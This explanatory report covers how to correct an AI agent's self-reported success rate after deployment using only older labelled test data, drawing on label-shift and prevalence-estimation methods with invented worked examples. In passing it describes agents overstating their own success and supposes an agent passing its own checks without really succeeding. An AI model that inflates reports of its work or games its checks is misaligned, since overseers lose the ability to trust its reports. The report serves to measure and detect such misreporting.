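# Correcting a deployed model's self-reported success rate without new labels

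## What a model's self-reported success rate is, and how deployment can make it wrong

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that works through a task in many steps, reading files, running commands and using the results to choose what to do next. Before release, its developers test it on tasks whose outcomes somebody has checked. After release, nobody checks the outcomes, and often the only ongoing measure of the agent's performance comes from its own statements that a job is done or its estimates of how likely it is that the job was done correctly. If the new tasks differ from the old ones, that measure may be wrong. The practical question is whether anyone can correct it using only the old checked tasks and the agent's reports on the new ones.

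The statistics behind this come from quantification, which estimates how common each class is in a set of unlabelled items. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (Tasche, 2023) traces one branch of that work back to at least 1966. With language models, the classifier and the thing it classifies can now be the same system.

Companies already publish self-reported success rates. In the January 2026 edition of its Economic Index, a recurring study of how people use the model Claude, Anthropic reported success rates of 67% for conversations in the Claude.ai app and 49% for requests through its developer interface, the API. Claude judged whether it had succeeded. To check these judgments, Anthropic's researchers compared them with human ratings on a small set of app transcripts and used internal and synthetic data for the API. They say the measure is directionally accurate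 but don't vouch for its exact level.

The mix of tasks behind a self-reported success rate can change quickly. Anthropic (2026) found in its next report that coursework fell from 19% to 12% of Claude.ai conversations between November 2025 and February 2026, while personal use rose from 35% to 42%. In the November sample, Claude had rated itself successful in 78% of conversations about managing everyday life and 61% of those about software development, so a change in the mix could shift the overall rate even if the model stayed the same.

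A fixed test set also differs from real use because users don't pick its tasks. The evaluation group METR estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes half of tasks that take a human about two hours, whereas the estimate from the API data was about three and a half hours. Anthropic's explanation is that users break long jobs into steps and bring tasks they already expect to work. The gap could also come from the model grading its own work too generously, and these figures don't rule that out.

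### The terms

The model either succeeds or fails at each task, and a label is a checked record of which happened. The success rate, or base rate, is the share of tasks in a given population that the model actually gets right. Epidemiologists call the same quantity prevalence. A report is the model's output about its own result, either a claim of success or failure or a confidence score.

An agent's score needs a precise target. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), the agent writes a whole number from 0 to 100 beside each action, and the number should match the chance that the whole task ends in success, given everything so far. The paper uses the final outcome as the target because a long task has many valid routes, which makes it hard to judge whether a single step was correct. A missing or garbled number counts as 50%, so an average of the reports can include values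 the agent never gave. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked for a similar estimate before, during and after a coding task, and found that some agents predicted 77% success but achieved 22%.

"Self-reported success rate" can mean two things: the model's average confidence over a set of tasks, or the share of tasks it marks as successes. The two can differ even on the same tasks.

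A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches what happens. Among all tasks it scores at 80%, 80% should succeed, and likewise at every other score. *TCE* (2023) writes the condition for a yes-or-no predictor in a form that comes to this:

P(success | confidence = q) = q, for every score q that the model uses.

A model's self-reported success rates can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for deciding which tasks to check. This would happen if the model reported its overall success rate for every task.

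The usual measure of a model's miscalibration is the expected calibration error. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) describes calculating it by sorting the scores into bins, finding the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each bin, and averaging those gaps, weighted by the number of cases in each bin. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) adopted it as the main measure for neural networks. Calculating the expected calibration error requires the share correct in every bin, so nobody can compute it directly on tasks whose results haven't been checked.

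Moreo (2025) proves in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction under Dataset Shift* that when scores are perfectly calibrated on a set of items, their average equals the true share of positives in that set. So if average confidence differs from the success rate, the scores are miscalibrated. But scores can be miscalibrated even when the two match, because overconfidence at some confidence levels can cancel underconfidence at others.

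Sensitivity is the share of real successes that the model reports as successes. The false positive rate is the share of real failures that it reports as successes. This rate equals one minus what medical papers call specificity. van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, points out that sensitivity is calculated only from positive cases (here, real successes) and specificity only from negative ones (real failures). Adding more failures therefore changes neither, provided the new failures resemble the old ones.

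### A worked example

In this invented example, an agent marks each finished task with low, medium or high confidence. Its developers have checked the outcomes of 1,000 tasks, the test data, and found that 700 succeeded and 300 failed. The agent then works on another 1,000 tasks, the deployment data, whose outcomes nobody knows. Papers in this field usually call the test data "source" and the deployment data "target".

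| Report | Test successes | Test failures | All test tasks | Success rate in testing | Deployment tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 70 | 210 | 280 | 25% | 460 |
| Medium | 210 | 60 | 270 | 78% | 240 |
| High | 420 | 30 | 450 | 93% | 300 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 | 70% | 1,000 |

If the three levels stand for stated probabilities of 25%, 78% and 93%, the agent is calibrated on the test data. Its expected calibration error is zero apart from rounding, and its average confidence equals its true success rate of 70%.

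In deployment the agent uses the same three levels with the same stated meanings, but low reports have become much more common. Average confidence is now

0.46 × 25% + 0.24 × 78% + 0.30 × 93% ≈ 58%.

If medium and high reports count as claims of success, the agent claimed 630 of its 700 successes in testing, a sensitivity of 90%, and 90 of its 300 failures, a false positive rate of 30%. That made 720 claims, or 72%, against a true success rate of 70%. The near match was partly luck, because the 90 false claims roughly offset the 70 successes that the agent had marked low. In deployment, claims fall to 540, or 54%.

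Both summaries of the reports have dropped, average confidence by 12 points and claims by 18. The true success rate could be 58%, 54% or some other figure, depending on what produced the extra low reports.

### Why calibration depends on the base rate

The levels got their meanings from a population in which 70% of tasks succeeded. Bayes' rule, which turns "how often do successes get this report?" into "how often does this report mean success?", shows how much those meanings owe to that 70%. It is easiest to follow in odds:

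odds of success given a report = odds of success overall × (share of successes that get the report ÷ share of failures that get it).

In testing, 30% of successes and 20% of failures received a medium report, a ratio of 1.5. The overall odds of success were 70 to 30. Multiplying these odds by 1.5 gives 3.5 to 1, or the 78% in the table.

If only half of the tasks in a different population succeed, but successes and failures each produce the three reports in the same proportions as before, the overall odds of success are 1 to 1. A medium report then means odds of 1.5 to 1, or 60%. The same calculation gives 12.5% instead of 25% for a low report, and 86% instead of 93% for a high one. The agent would still state its old figures, so its average confidence would be 62% against a true success rate of 50%. Its expected calibration error would rise from zero to 12 points, even though the model had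 not changed and responded to each kind of task as it had in testing.

The old scores are too high when the new tasks are harder and too low when they are easier. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, give an example of scores that become too low. They drew points from two overlapping clouds, equally common in testing, and scored each point with the exact probability that it came from the second cloud. No predictor could do better on that data. Then they raised the second cloud's share to 80%. Most points with scores between 0.4 and 0.6 now came from the second cloud, although the scores implied a roughly even split. By Bayes' rule, a point with a score of 0.5 has a 0.8 probability of coming from the second cloud in the new population.

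Calibration therefore depends on both the model and the population it is used on. If a model was well calibrated in testing, we can't assume it will be in deployment without further reason to think that each score still corresponds to the same success rate.

### Two kinds of shift

Any correction depends on an assumption about what stayed the same between test and deployment, which this report calls the anchoring assumption. Most papers use one of two such assumptions.

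Under prior-probability shift, also called label shift, the base rate changes while the distribution of inputs or reports given the outcome stays fixed. Diagnosis is the standard example. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, describe a pneumonia detector trained in August on chest X-rays from patients of whom 0.1% had the disease. In January it flags 5% of patients. An outbreak changes how many people are ill, but pneumonia presumably looks the same on an X-ray in both months. A cough is a much stronger sign of pneumonia during an epidemic, however, so a score learned in August is out of date. Lipton, Wang and Smola suspect that the true rate in January is above 5%, because the detector's scores for unclear images still reflect the low August rate.

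Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs or scores changes while the chance of the outcome given the input or score stays fixed. Van Amsterdam gives the example of forecasting heart attacks from age and cholesterol. A specialist hospital sees more high-risk patients than a general practitioner does, but two people with the same risk factors may well face the same risk in either place. The hospital's patients have more heart attacks, but a calibrated forecast remains calibrated there.

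| | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Prior-probability shift | The share of successes | How often successes and failures each get a given report |
| Covariate shift (in the scores) | How often each report occurs | How often a given report means success |

*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) lists a further type, concept shift, in which neither relation stays fixed, and there neither anchor holds.

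The two assumptions also differ in whether they carry over from tasks to the model's reports about them. Lipton and colleagues prove that if the distribution of inputs given the outcome is stable, so is the distribution of anything a fixed model computes from those inputs, including its claims and scores. Covariate shift doesn't guarantee that the success rate for a given report is stable. Suppose 60% of medium reports in testing were for bug fixes, which succeed 90% of the time, and 40% were for database migrations, which succeed 60% of the time. Medium reports then have a 78% success rate overall. If the proportions reverse, that rate falls to 72%, even though the success rate for each type of task hasn't changed. According to Tasche's general condition, covariate shift carries over to the score under every new mix only if the score contains all the information about the outcome that the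 full input contains.

### Which way the causes run

Researchers usually choose between the assumptions by asking what causes what. In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) assume that the mechanism turning a cause into its effect does not depend on how often the cause occurs. For example, someone who intends to write a 7 produces the same kind of image even if 7s become rarer. A model that reads the digit from the image infers a cause from its effect, so the natural assumption is prior-probability shift. When a model predicts an effect from its causes, such as heart attacks from cholesterol, the natural assumption is covariate shift.

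Van Amsterdam concludes that diagnostic models should keep their sensitivity and specificity in a new medical setting but lose their calibration, and that prognostic models should do the reverse. He checked part of this against published validations of cardiovascular models and found that the ability to separate cases from non-cases did vary more for prognostic models. This is weak evidence because only 11 of the 342 models he could use were diagnostic.

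An agent's reports can have features of both prognosis and diagnosis. An estimate made before work starts, from the task description and the state of the code, looks like prognosis. A judgment made afterwards, from error messages and test logs that a faulty solution produced, looks more like diagnosis. Yet the finished patch also determines whether the hidden tests pass, which is again closer to prognosis. The difficulty of the task may also drive both the evidence and the outcome, in which case, on van Amsterdam's analysis, neither relation need carry over. The causal argument gives a reason to prefer one anchor in a particular deployment, but it depends on a judgment about how the reports arise, and Tasche notes that the two kinds of shift cannot be distinguished from the data alone.

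### No fresh labels is different from no labels

Correcting a success rate without new labels still requires existing ones. Lipton and colleagues assume labelled examples from the old population and unlabelled ones from the new, and Moreo describes the same arrangement for recent methods of calibrating under shift. These methods remove the need to check deployment outcomes, but someone must already have checked enough test tasks to estimate how successes and failures are each reported.

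In the worked example, a correction may therefore use every test column of the table plus the deployment counts of 460, 240 and 300. Without the test columns, those three counts would be compatible with any success rate from 0% to 100%, because they record how often the agent reported "high" but not how often "high" was right.

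## What unlabeled data can and cannot determine

In the worked example, 46% of the deployment reports were low. Another 1,000 tasks from the same population might give 44% or 48%, and a million would give the population's rate almost exactly. But without outcomes, even a million tasks wouldn't show how often the model fails when it gives a low report.

Statisticians distinguish estimation, which is about how close a finite sample gets to the right value, from identification, which is about whether an unlimited supply of the available data would leave only one value possible. *A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020) traces the word "identifiability" to a 1949 paper by Koopmans, who wanted to separate the limits that remain with infinite data from the errors of small samples.

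Their definition starts from a set of possible situations, each of which fixes both what an observer would see and the quantity the observer wants to know. The quantity is identifiable from an observation if it has the same value in every situation that could have produced that observation. Otherwise, its values across those situations form the identification region.

For a deployed agent, a situation specifies how often each report occurs with each outcome, both in testing and in deployment. The observer sees all of the test frequencies but only the report frequencies from deployment, and wants to know the deployment success rate. An anchoring assumption rules out some situations without adding observations.

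### Why any success rate fits the same reports

Write r(low), r(medium) and r(high) for the chance of success in deployment after each report. Then

success rate = 0.46 × r(low) + 0.24 × r(medium) + 0.30 × r(high).

The deployment data supply the three weights, only two of which are free because they must add up to 1. The weights don't determine the three success chances, which remain unknown. The test data gave 25%, 78% and 93% for these chances, but in a different population, so using them for deployment requires an assumption.

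We can prove that the success rate is not identifiable by assigning each of the three report values any success chance between 0 and 1. We keep the agent's deployment reports as they were and draw each outcome at random, using the chance assigned to its report. Setting all three chances to the same value gives that success rate without changing the reports, so the same reports are compatible with any rate from 0% to 100%. The argument also works for continuous scores, with a curve from score to success probability replacing the three chances.

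Requiring that higher confidence never mean lower success does not help determine the overall success rate, because a flat curve of success against confidence meets that requirement at any height. Even if success must strictly rise with confidence, the overall rate could be about 2%, with chances of 1%, 2% and 3% at three confidence levels, or about 98%, with chances of 97%, 98% and 99%.

Unlabeled data cannot determine calibration either. If each coin lands on success with exactly the stated probability, the agent is perfectly calibrated. If every coin lands on failure, the same reports have a calibration error of 58 points, which is the agent's average confidence. Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, uses the first construction to prove that, without labels, nobody can refute a claim that answers to a single question are calibrated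 if that question's answer is open.

Using a second model to grade the work does not automatically supply the missing information either. If a grader approves 60% of the tasks, the true success rate could be 60%, if the grader makes no errors, or two thirds, if it approves 80% of successes and 20% of failures. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) proves that with one annotator of unknown reliability, a continuum of error rates and true success rates fits the same data, and the true calibration error is not generally identifiable.

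### One set of counts, two answers

If each stated confidence has the same success rate in deployment as in testing, an assumption called covariate shift in the scores, then the three unknowns equal their test values. Because the agent was calibrated in testing, its overall success rate is then its average confidence, 58%. For an agent that was not calibrated, the average would use the success rates measured in testing instead of the stated probabilities.

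Now suppose instead that successes and failures each produce the three reports as often as they did in testing, which is prior-probability shift. Successes were marked low, medium and high 10%, 30% and 60% of the time, and failures 70%, 20% and 10% of the time. The only unknown is the new success rate, π, and each report gives an equation for it:

- Low: 0.10π + 0.70(1 − π) = 0.46
- Medium: 0.30π + 0.20(1 − π) = 0.24
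- High: 0.60π + 0.10(1 − π) = 0.30

All three give π = 40%. The two assumptions fill in the missing outcomes differently:

| Report | Deployment tasks | Successes if each report keeps its meaning | Successes if reporting behaviour stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 460 | 115 (25%) | 40 (9%) |
| Medium | 240 | 187 (78%) | 120 (50%) |
| High | 300 | 280 (93%) | 240 (80%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 582 (58%) | 400 (40%) |

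Each assumption fixes one relation between reports and outcomes and lets the other change. If the true success rate is 58%, the agent's sensitivity has fallen from 90% to 80% and its false positive rate from 30% to about 18%. If it is 40%, those two rates are unchanged, but tasks with a medium report now succeed 50% of the time, down from 78%. Under either assumption, the 54% of tasks that the agent claimed as successes is not the true success rate.

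The agreement of the three equations does not show that 40% is correct, because the 58% answer also fits the counts perfectly. The agreement is a real check on the 40% answer, since there are two free observations and only one unknown, which leaves one observation to test it. But the 58% answer would have fitted any counts, because it places no restriction on how often each report occurs.

The true rate could also lie outside the range between the two figures. If the agent now succeeded half as often at each reported value as it did in testing, perhaps because it had begun to pass its own checks without succeeding, the true rate would be 29% and the reports would look the same.

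Both assumptions also depend on the test data. Assuming that reports keep their meaning works only for kinds of report that appeared in testing. If 5% of deployment reports were of a kind that never appeared in testing, their success rate could be anything, so the overall success rate could only be narrowed to a range five percentage points wide. Assuming that reporting behaviour is fixed helps only if successes and failures produced different mixes of reports in testing. Otherwise, every value of π would predict the same deployment counts.

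The choice of categories also matters. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) calls covariate shift fragile because it can stop holding when the information is simplified, as it did earlier when bug fixes were pooled with database migrations. Merging the agent's medium and high reports into a single "claimed success" category gives claims a test success rate of 87.5%. Applying that rate to deployment gives 59% instead of 58%, because the mix of medium and high reports is different there. The gap is small, but it means that "claims keep their meaning" and "scores keep their meaning" are different assumptions. The merger does not change the 40% answer.

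### No method suits every shift

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this result for classifiers, whose success rate is their accuracy. The result assumes that the analyst knows exactly how inputs and true classes are jointly distributed in testing, but only how inputs are distributed in deployment.

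Under their Proposition 1, an arbitrary classifier's deployment accuracy is identifiable if and only if the analyst's knowledge and any assumptions about the shift leave only one possible value for the probability of each class given each input.

The "if" part holds because once we know the chance of each class for every input, we know the chance that the classifier's answer is right, and averaging that chance over the deployment inputs gives the accuracy.

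For the "only if" part, suppose two versions of those chances remain possible and differ on some inputs. We can build a classifier that answers "class 0" wherever the first version makes class 1 more likely than the second does, and "class 1" wherever it makes class 1 less likely. Wherever the versions differ, this classifier is wrong more often under the first. These differences cannot cancel, so its overall accuracy is lower under the first version, even though the two versions agree on everything the analyst can see.

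The proposition has to allow any classifier because the differences might cancel for a particular one. For example, if the agent's low reports succeeded 40% of the time instead of 25%, that would add 69 successes, and if its high reports succeeded 70% of the time instead of 93%, that would remove 69. The total would still be 582, although two of the three success chances would have changed. Outside knowledge of the base rate could therefore determine the total but not the calibration of each score.

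It follows from the proposition that no method of estimating accuracy works under every kind of shift (Corollary 1). Given the same test data and unlabelled inputs, a method must return the same estimate. If two kinds of shift could have produced those inputs with different accuracies, the estimate is wrong for at least one of them. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that this limit applies to the method they propose in the same paper, which estimates accuracy from the share of inputs above a confidence threshold.

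Their Example 1 illustrates the corollary with two bell curves of equal width, one for each class. In testing, a share α of the inputs comes from the first curve. In deployment, the unlabelled inputs have exactly the distribution of a mixture in which that share is β. This could reflect prior-probability shift, where β is the new share of the first class, or covariate shift, where the chance of each class at each point is the same as in testing and only the distribution of inputs has changed.

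Suppose the curves are centred at −1 and 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and the first curve's share falls from 50% to 20%. Under prior-probability shift, 80% of the deployment inputs belong to the second class. Under covariate shift, averaging the old class probabilities over the new inputs puts that share at only about 66.5%. A classifier that always answers "second class" is therefore right either 80% or about 66.5% of the time, and we can't determine which from unlabelled inputs, however many we have.

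In the numerical example above, a classifier that divides the line halfway between the two centres is right 84% of the time under either assumption. Garg and colleagues are therefore wrong to say that the two assumptions imply different errors for every classifier. Their claim comes from a sign error in the last step of their derivation. The corollary still holds, because it needs only one classifier with two possible accuracies.

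### What it costs to cover both possibilities

Someone who cannot choose between 58% and 40% could report 49%, but would be off by nine points either way. Two recent papers find similar drawbacks in related problems.

Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, study classifiers that return a set of plausible classes for each input. The set should contain the right answer often enough for every class, not just on average. They construct two deployment populations with identical unlabelled inputs. In the first, one class occurs only in one region of the inputs, and in the second it also occurs in another region. A rule that must work for both populations has to include that class in the other region too, so its sets are needlessly large for the first population. Han, Qu and colleagues state that the result covers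 unrestricted shift and doesn't rule out guarantees under covariate shift or prior-probability shift.

Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, studies detectors that flag unfamiliar inputs. Harmless drift in ordinary inputs can produce the same unlabelled stream as the arrival of foreign inputs that resemble the more unusual ordinary ones. If a detector must keep its false alarms to 10% under harmless drift, and 5% of the inputs in the second case are foreign, it can catch at most 69% of the foreign inputs.

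Unlabelled data can sometimes rule out some possibilities, though. *Beyond Discrepancy* (Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri, 2024) describes a learner who knows that one of two coordinates is enough to classify both the old data and the new, but not which one. If one coordinate classifies the old data badly, the old labels are enough to rule it out. If both classify the old data well but one places the new points far from any old point, unlabelled data are enough to rule that one out. If the two coordinates look equally good on both counts, the learner needs new labels to choose between them.

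The agent's counts are an example of that last case, since both anchors fit them exactly, but other counts might not have fit both. Successes receive a medium report 30% of the time and failures 20%, so any mixture of the two must contain between 20% and 30% medium reports. If only 10% of deployment reports had been medium, reporting behaviour could not have stayed fixed.

### Calibration, quantification and accuracy prediction

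Besides the overall success rate, a developer may want calibrated scores or an estimate of how often the agent's verdicts on its own work are right. Moreo proves that, when there are two classes, a perfect solution to any one of these three problems yields perfect solutions to the other two.

The proof uses three hypothetical oracles. A calibrator takes a classifier and an unlabelled set, and returns scores that are calibrated on that set. A quantifier takes an unlabelled set and returns its share of positives. An accuracy predictor takes a classifier and an unlabelled set, and returns the share of items the classifier gets right. In the running example, a positive is a successful task, and the classifier is the agent judging its own work. Medium and high reports count as claims of success.

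Averaging the calibrated scores is enough to get from calibration to quantification. One can predict accuracy by splitting the tasks by the classifier's verdict and calibrating each part separately. Among tasks claimed as successes, the average calibrated score is the share of correct claims. Among tasks claimed as failures, one minus the average is the share of correctly reported failures. The overall accuracy is the average of these two shares, weighted by the number of tasks in each part.

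An accuracy predictor can also stand in for a quantifier. If the 40% answer is right, the agent's claims are correct for 360 of the 540 tasks it claimed, and its reports of failure are correct for 420 of the other 460. An oracle asked about each group would return 66.7% and 91.3%. Among claimed successes, accuracy is the success rate. Among reported failures, the success rate is one minus the accuracy, or 8.7%. Combining them gives

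0.54 × 66.7% + 0.46 × 8.7% = 40%.

The agent's verdicts are right for 780 of the 1,000 tasks, although only 400 tasks succeed.

Going from quantification to calibration requires more of the oracle. The quantifier must return the share of positives among the items with each score, and that share becomes their new score. In the example, this takes three calls, which return 9%, 50% and 80%. Chaining these steps gives the remaining links.

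The quantifier must therefore estimate the success rate correctly for every subset of items that share a score, not just for the whole set. Suppose a developer learned that 40% of the deployment tasks had succeeded and lowered every score by 18 points to match, giving new scores of 7%, 60% and 75%. The average score across all tasks would be right, but the medium score would still be ten points too high if reporting behaviour had stayed fixed.

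A practical quantifier can be right about a whole set of tasks and still fail badly on subsets of it. The "low" equation gave a success rate of 40% for all 1,000 tasks. For the 460 tasks with low reports, the equation becomes 0.10π + 0.70(1 − π) = 1, because every report is low, and its solution is an impossible π = −50%. The equation assumes that successes and failures produce reports in their usual proportions, and selecting tasks by their report violates that assumption. Moreo's equivalence applies to perfect oracles. It can inspire new methods, as it did in Moreo's own experiments, but it doesn't turn a good estimate of the success rate into calibrated scores.

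The same gap between a correct average and correct scores appears when the anchor is a second model. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines when a second model, assumed to be calibrated, can improve a first one without labels. In its example, the first model gives an investment a 10% chance of doubling in half of the cases and a 70% chance in the other half, so its average is 40%. The second model always gives 50%. If the second model is calibrated, the true rate is 50%, so the first model is not calibrated.

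Changing the first model's forecasts to 20% and 80% is the smallest change that removes the contradiction, and it lowers the model's average squared error whatever the outcomes are. The true rates in the two groups could still be 0% and 100%, or 50% and 50%. Kong and colleagues prove that, for forecasts that give a probability for every possible outcome, a guaranteed improvement is possible if and only if no pattern of outcomes could make both models calibrated. If the two models are compatible, comparison with the reference can't guarantee an improvement, even if the first model is badly calibrated.

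### Does self-evaluation carry "zero information"?

*The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) states the negative result much more strongly. Its "self-verification impossibility" theorem covers every estimate of a model's calibration error that uses no true labels, including estimates based on another model's verdicts or on agreement among repeated answers. According to Wang, self-evaluation without labels provides "exactly zero information about calibration".

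The proof compares two worlds in which the inputs, answers and confidence scores are identical. The model is calibrated in one and badly miscalibrated in the other. An estimator without labels returns the same estimate in both, so in at least one of them its error is at least half the difference between the two calibration errors.

This reasoning is sound in outline, but the second world is impossible as Wang describes it. In the case Wang emphasises, success exceeds stated confidence by 100 percentage points at every score, so a task with a stated confidence of 95% would need a 195% probability of success. The size of Wang's bound therefore doesn't follow from the proof.

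A world in which every task fails is a valid second world. Its calibration error equals the average confidence, which is 58 points in the running example. An estimator without labels cannot distinguish this world from the calibrated one, so its estimate must be off by at least 29 points in one of them. The impossibility result still holds, with a bound that depends on the scores.

The theorem supports "zero information" only when no anchoring assumption is available, because it lets confidence and success be related in almost any way. Wang extends it in an appendix to argue that a monitor trained on old data cannot detect miscalibration on new data without new labels, but such a monitor can if reporting behaviour has stayed fixed. The stated 25%, 78% and 93% then correspond to true rates of 9%, 50% and 80%, so we can calculate the 18-point calibration error without new labels.

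Under prior-probability shift, the possible calibration errors form a family with one parameter, the new base rate, and the unlabelled reports are enough to find it. Wang comes close to allowing for this case in saying that access to a model's internals can help if it narrows the possible errors to a family with a few parameters.

Wang's experiments don't support the stronger wording. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, three models were more accurate where they were more confident, but for two of the three Wang found no significant correlation between confidence and the size of the calibration gap. Wang computed these correlations across bins of confidence scores, and some use very few bins. One reported result, a correlation of −0.50 with a p-value of 0.67, is what three data points would give. A test that small would miss most real relationships. Even a true correlation of zero would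 show only that confidence is a poor guide to its own error, not that every label-free estimate must fail.

Unlabeled data can also reveal some miscalibration without an anchor. Suppose a model gives an 80% chance that a task succeeded and, asked separately, an 80% chance that it failed. The two answers should add up to 100%. If they add up to 160% on average, they cannot both be calibrated, and Kato shows that the average calibration error across the two questions must be at least 30 points. Kato tested four models on two data sets, and the lower bound was positive for all seven combinations that passed a pilot study, with values from 0.029 to 0.194.

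Such a bound cannot show which of the two answers is wrong, and a bound of zero is not evidence that the model is accurate. A model that gives every task an 80% chance of success and a 20% chance of failure passes the check even if every task fails. The check also cannot be applied to the agent in the running example, because it files only one report per task and there is no second answer to compare.

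## Correcting the share of tasks a model says it completed

The 40% answer assumes that the agent's reporting behaviour hasn't changed since testing. If so, the success rate can be calculated from the share of deployment tasks the agent claimed as successes, its sensitivity and its false positive rate.

A claim can come from a real success that the agent recognised or from a failure that it took for a success. By the law of total probability, the two add up:

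claimed rate = sensitivity × success rate + false positive rate × (1 − success rate).

If every task failed, the agent would still claim 30% of them. If every task succeeded, it would claim 90%. Between those extremes, each extra percentage point of success adds 0.6 points of claims. Solving for the success rate gives

success rate = (claimed rate − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate).

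For the agent's deployment tasks, that is

(0.54 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 40%.

The agent claimed to have completed 72% of tasks in the test data, and the formula corrects this to the true rate of 70%. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* points out that the correction removes the classifier's own bias, so it is useful even when the base rate hasn't changed.

That bias changes with the success rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that grade other models' answers, and its main example is a judge with the same sensitivity and false positive rate as this agent. When fewer than 75% of answers are correct, the judge approves more wrong answers than it rejects correct ones, so the raw rate is too high. Above 75%, the raw rate is too low. The agent's success rate in testing was 70%, close to 75%, so its self-reported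 rate was only two points too high. At a success rate of 40%, the self-reported rate is 14 points too high.

### From screening tests to machine learning

Epidemiologists call this formula the Rogan-Gladen estimator. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen set it out in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) and showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is. Lipton and colleagues developed a general version in 2018 and learned after submitting their paper that epidemiologists had published an antecedent in 1966.

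In machine learning, the uncorrected method is called "classify and count" and the corrected one is called "adjusted count". *Quantifying counts and costs via classification* (Forman, 2008) gives the example of tracking influenza cases month by month with an imperfect classifier. In an earlier experiment by Forman, a classifier trained on 100 positives and 100 negatives scored nearly 90% on the F-measure, which combines the share of real positives it finds with the share of its positive calls that are right. Its raw count was still a poor estimate of the number of positives once their share changed.

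*Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* (2017) shows that, under prior-probability shift and with unlimited data, adjusted count returns the true share for any classifier whose output is related to the true class at all. The estimate therefore shouldn't depend on the cutoff, and the earlier equation that counted only the agent's high reports as claims also gave 40%. If different cutoffs gave very different estimates, that would suggest that the assumption of prior-probability shift is wrong.

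### More than two classes

Lipton and colleagues call their general version black-box shift estimation because it uses only a model's outputs and works even if the model is biased or uncalibrated. Suppose a model sorts support tickets into billing questions, bug reports and everything else. In this invented table, the three middle columns come from labelled test tickets, and the last comes from unlabelled deployment tickets.

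| Model's label | True billing tickets | True bug tickets | True other tickets | Share of labels in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 90% | 10% | 20% | 31% |
| Bug | 5% | 70% | 30% | 37% |
| Other | 5% | 20% | 50% | 32% |

The middle columns form the model's confusion matrix. Each row gives an equation like the one for the agent's claims. For the billing label it is

0.90 × billing + 0.10 × bug + 0.20 × other = 0.31,

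where the unknowns are the true class shares. Solving the three equations together, which amounts to inverting the matrix, gives 20% billing, 30% bug and 50% other. The raw labels had made "other" look like a third of the tickets when it was half.

The solution is unique only if the matrix is invertible, meaning that no column is a weighted combination of the others. If the model labelled bug tickets and other tickets in identical proportions, developers could estimate the combined share of the two classes from its labels, but not the share of each. Lipton and colleagues say the condition holds in the typical case where a model uses each label more often for its own class than for any other class. With four or more classes, the matrix can still fail to be invertible in that case, because an even mix of two classes can produce the same proportions of labels as an even mix of two others. Developers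 can check the matrix on the test data, which must include examples of every class that occurs in deployment.

A matrix that is close to failing the condition gives unreliable answers too. Lipton and colleagues prove an error bound for the ratios of new to old class shares. This bound grows without limit as the matrix's smallest eigenvalue approaches zero, where the matrix is no longer invertible. Their matrix contains the joint frequencies of labels and classes, so for a perfect classifier this eigenvalue equals the smallest class share in the test data. Rare classes therefore loosen the bound however good the model is.

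Once the new class shares are available, so is the classifier's new accuracy. A model's recall for a class is the share of that class it labels correctly, and prior-probability shift leaves recalls unchanged. Accuracy is the average recall, weighted by the class shares. If the test tickets were 50% billing, 30% bug and 20% other, accuracy in testing was

0.50 × 90% + 0.30 × 70% + 0.20 × 50% = 76%.

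Accuracy falls to 64% with the deployment shares, because the class the model handles worst has become the most common. The agent's verdicts on its own work lose accuracy in the same way, from 84% in testing to the 78% found earlier.

*LEAP* (Volpi, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2025) predicts accuracy under prior-probability shift with a system of linear equations and an estimate of the new class shares. In the paper's experiments, this method tended to outperform existing accuracy predictors under this kind of shift. The follow-up by the same authors, *Uncertainty-aware classifier accuracy prediction under prior probability shift* (2026), adds intervals around the predictions.

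### How uncertain the corrected rate is

The 40% comes from finite samples, and the correction magnifies their errors. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give the variance formula from the 1978 paper. In the terms used here, it is

variance = [c(1 − c)/n + (1 − π)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + π² s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)²,

where c is the claimed rate among n deployment tasks, π is the corrected success rate, f is the false positive rate measured on m₀ failures, and s is the sensitivity measured on m₁ successes. The example's numbers give these three terms inside the brackets:

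| Source of error | Sample | Term | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed rate in deployment | 1,000 tasks | 0.000248 | 48% |
| False positive rate | 300 test failures | 0.000252 | 48% |
| Sensitivity | 700 test successes | 0.000021 | 4% |

Dividing the total by 0.60² and taking the square root gives a standard error of 3.8 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 33% to 47%. The raw claimed rate has a narrower interval, 54% plus or minus 3 points, but it is centred on the wrong value if reporting behaviour has stayed fixed.

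The false positive rate contributes far more uncertainty than the sensitivity because the developers measured it on fewer tasks, it is closer to 50%, and it applies to failures, which make up most deployment tasks. More deployment tasks would narrow the margin, but not below 5.4 points either side, because all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the old labels.

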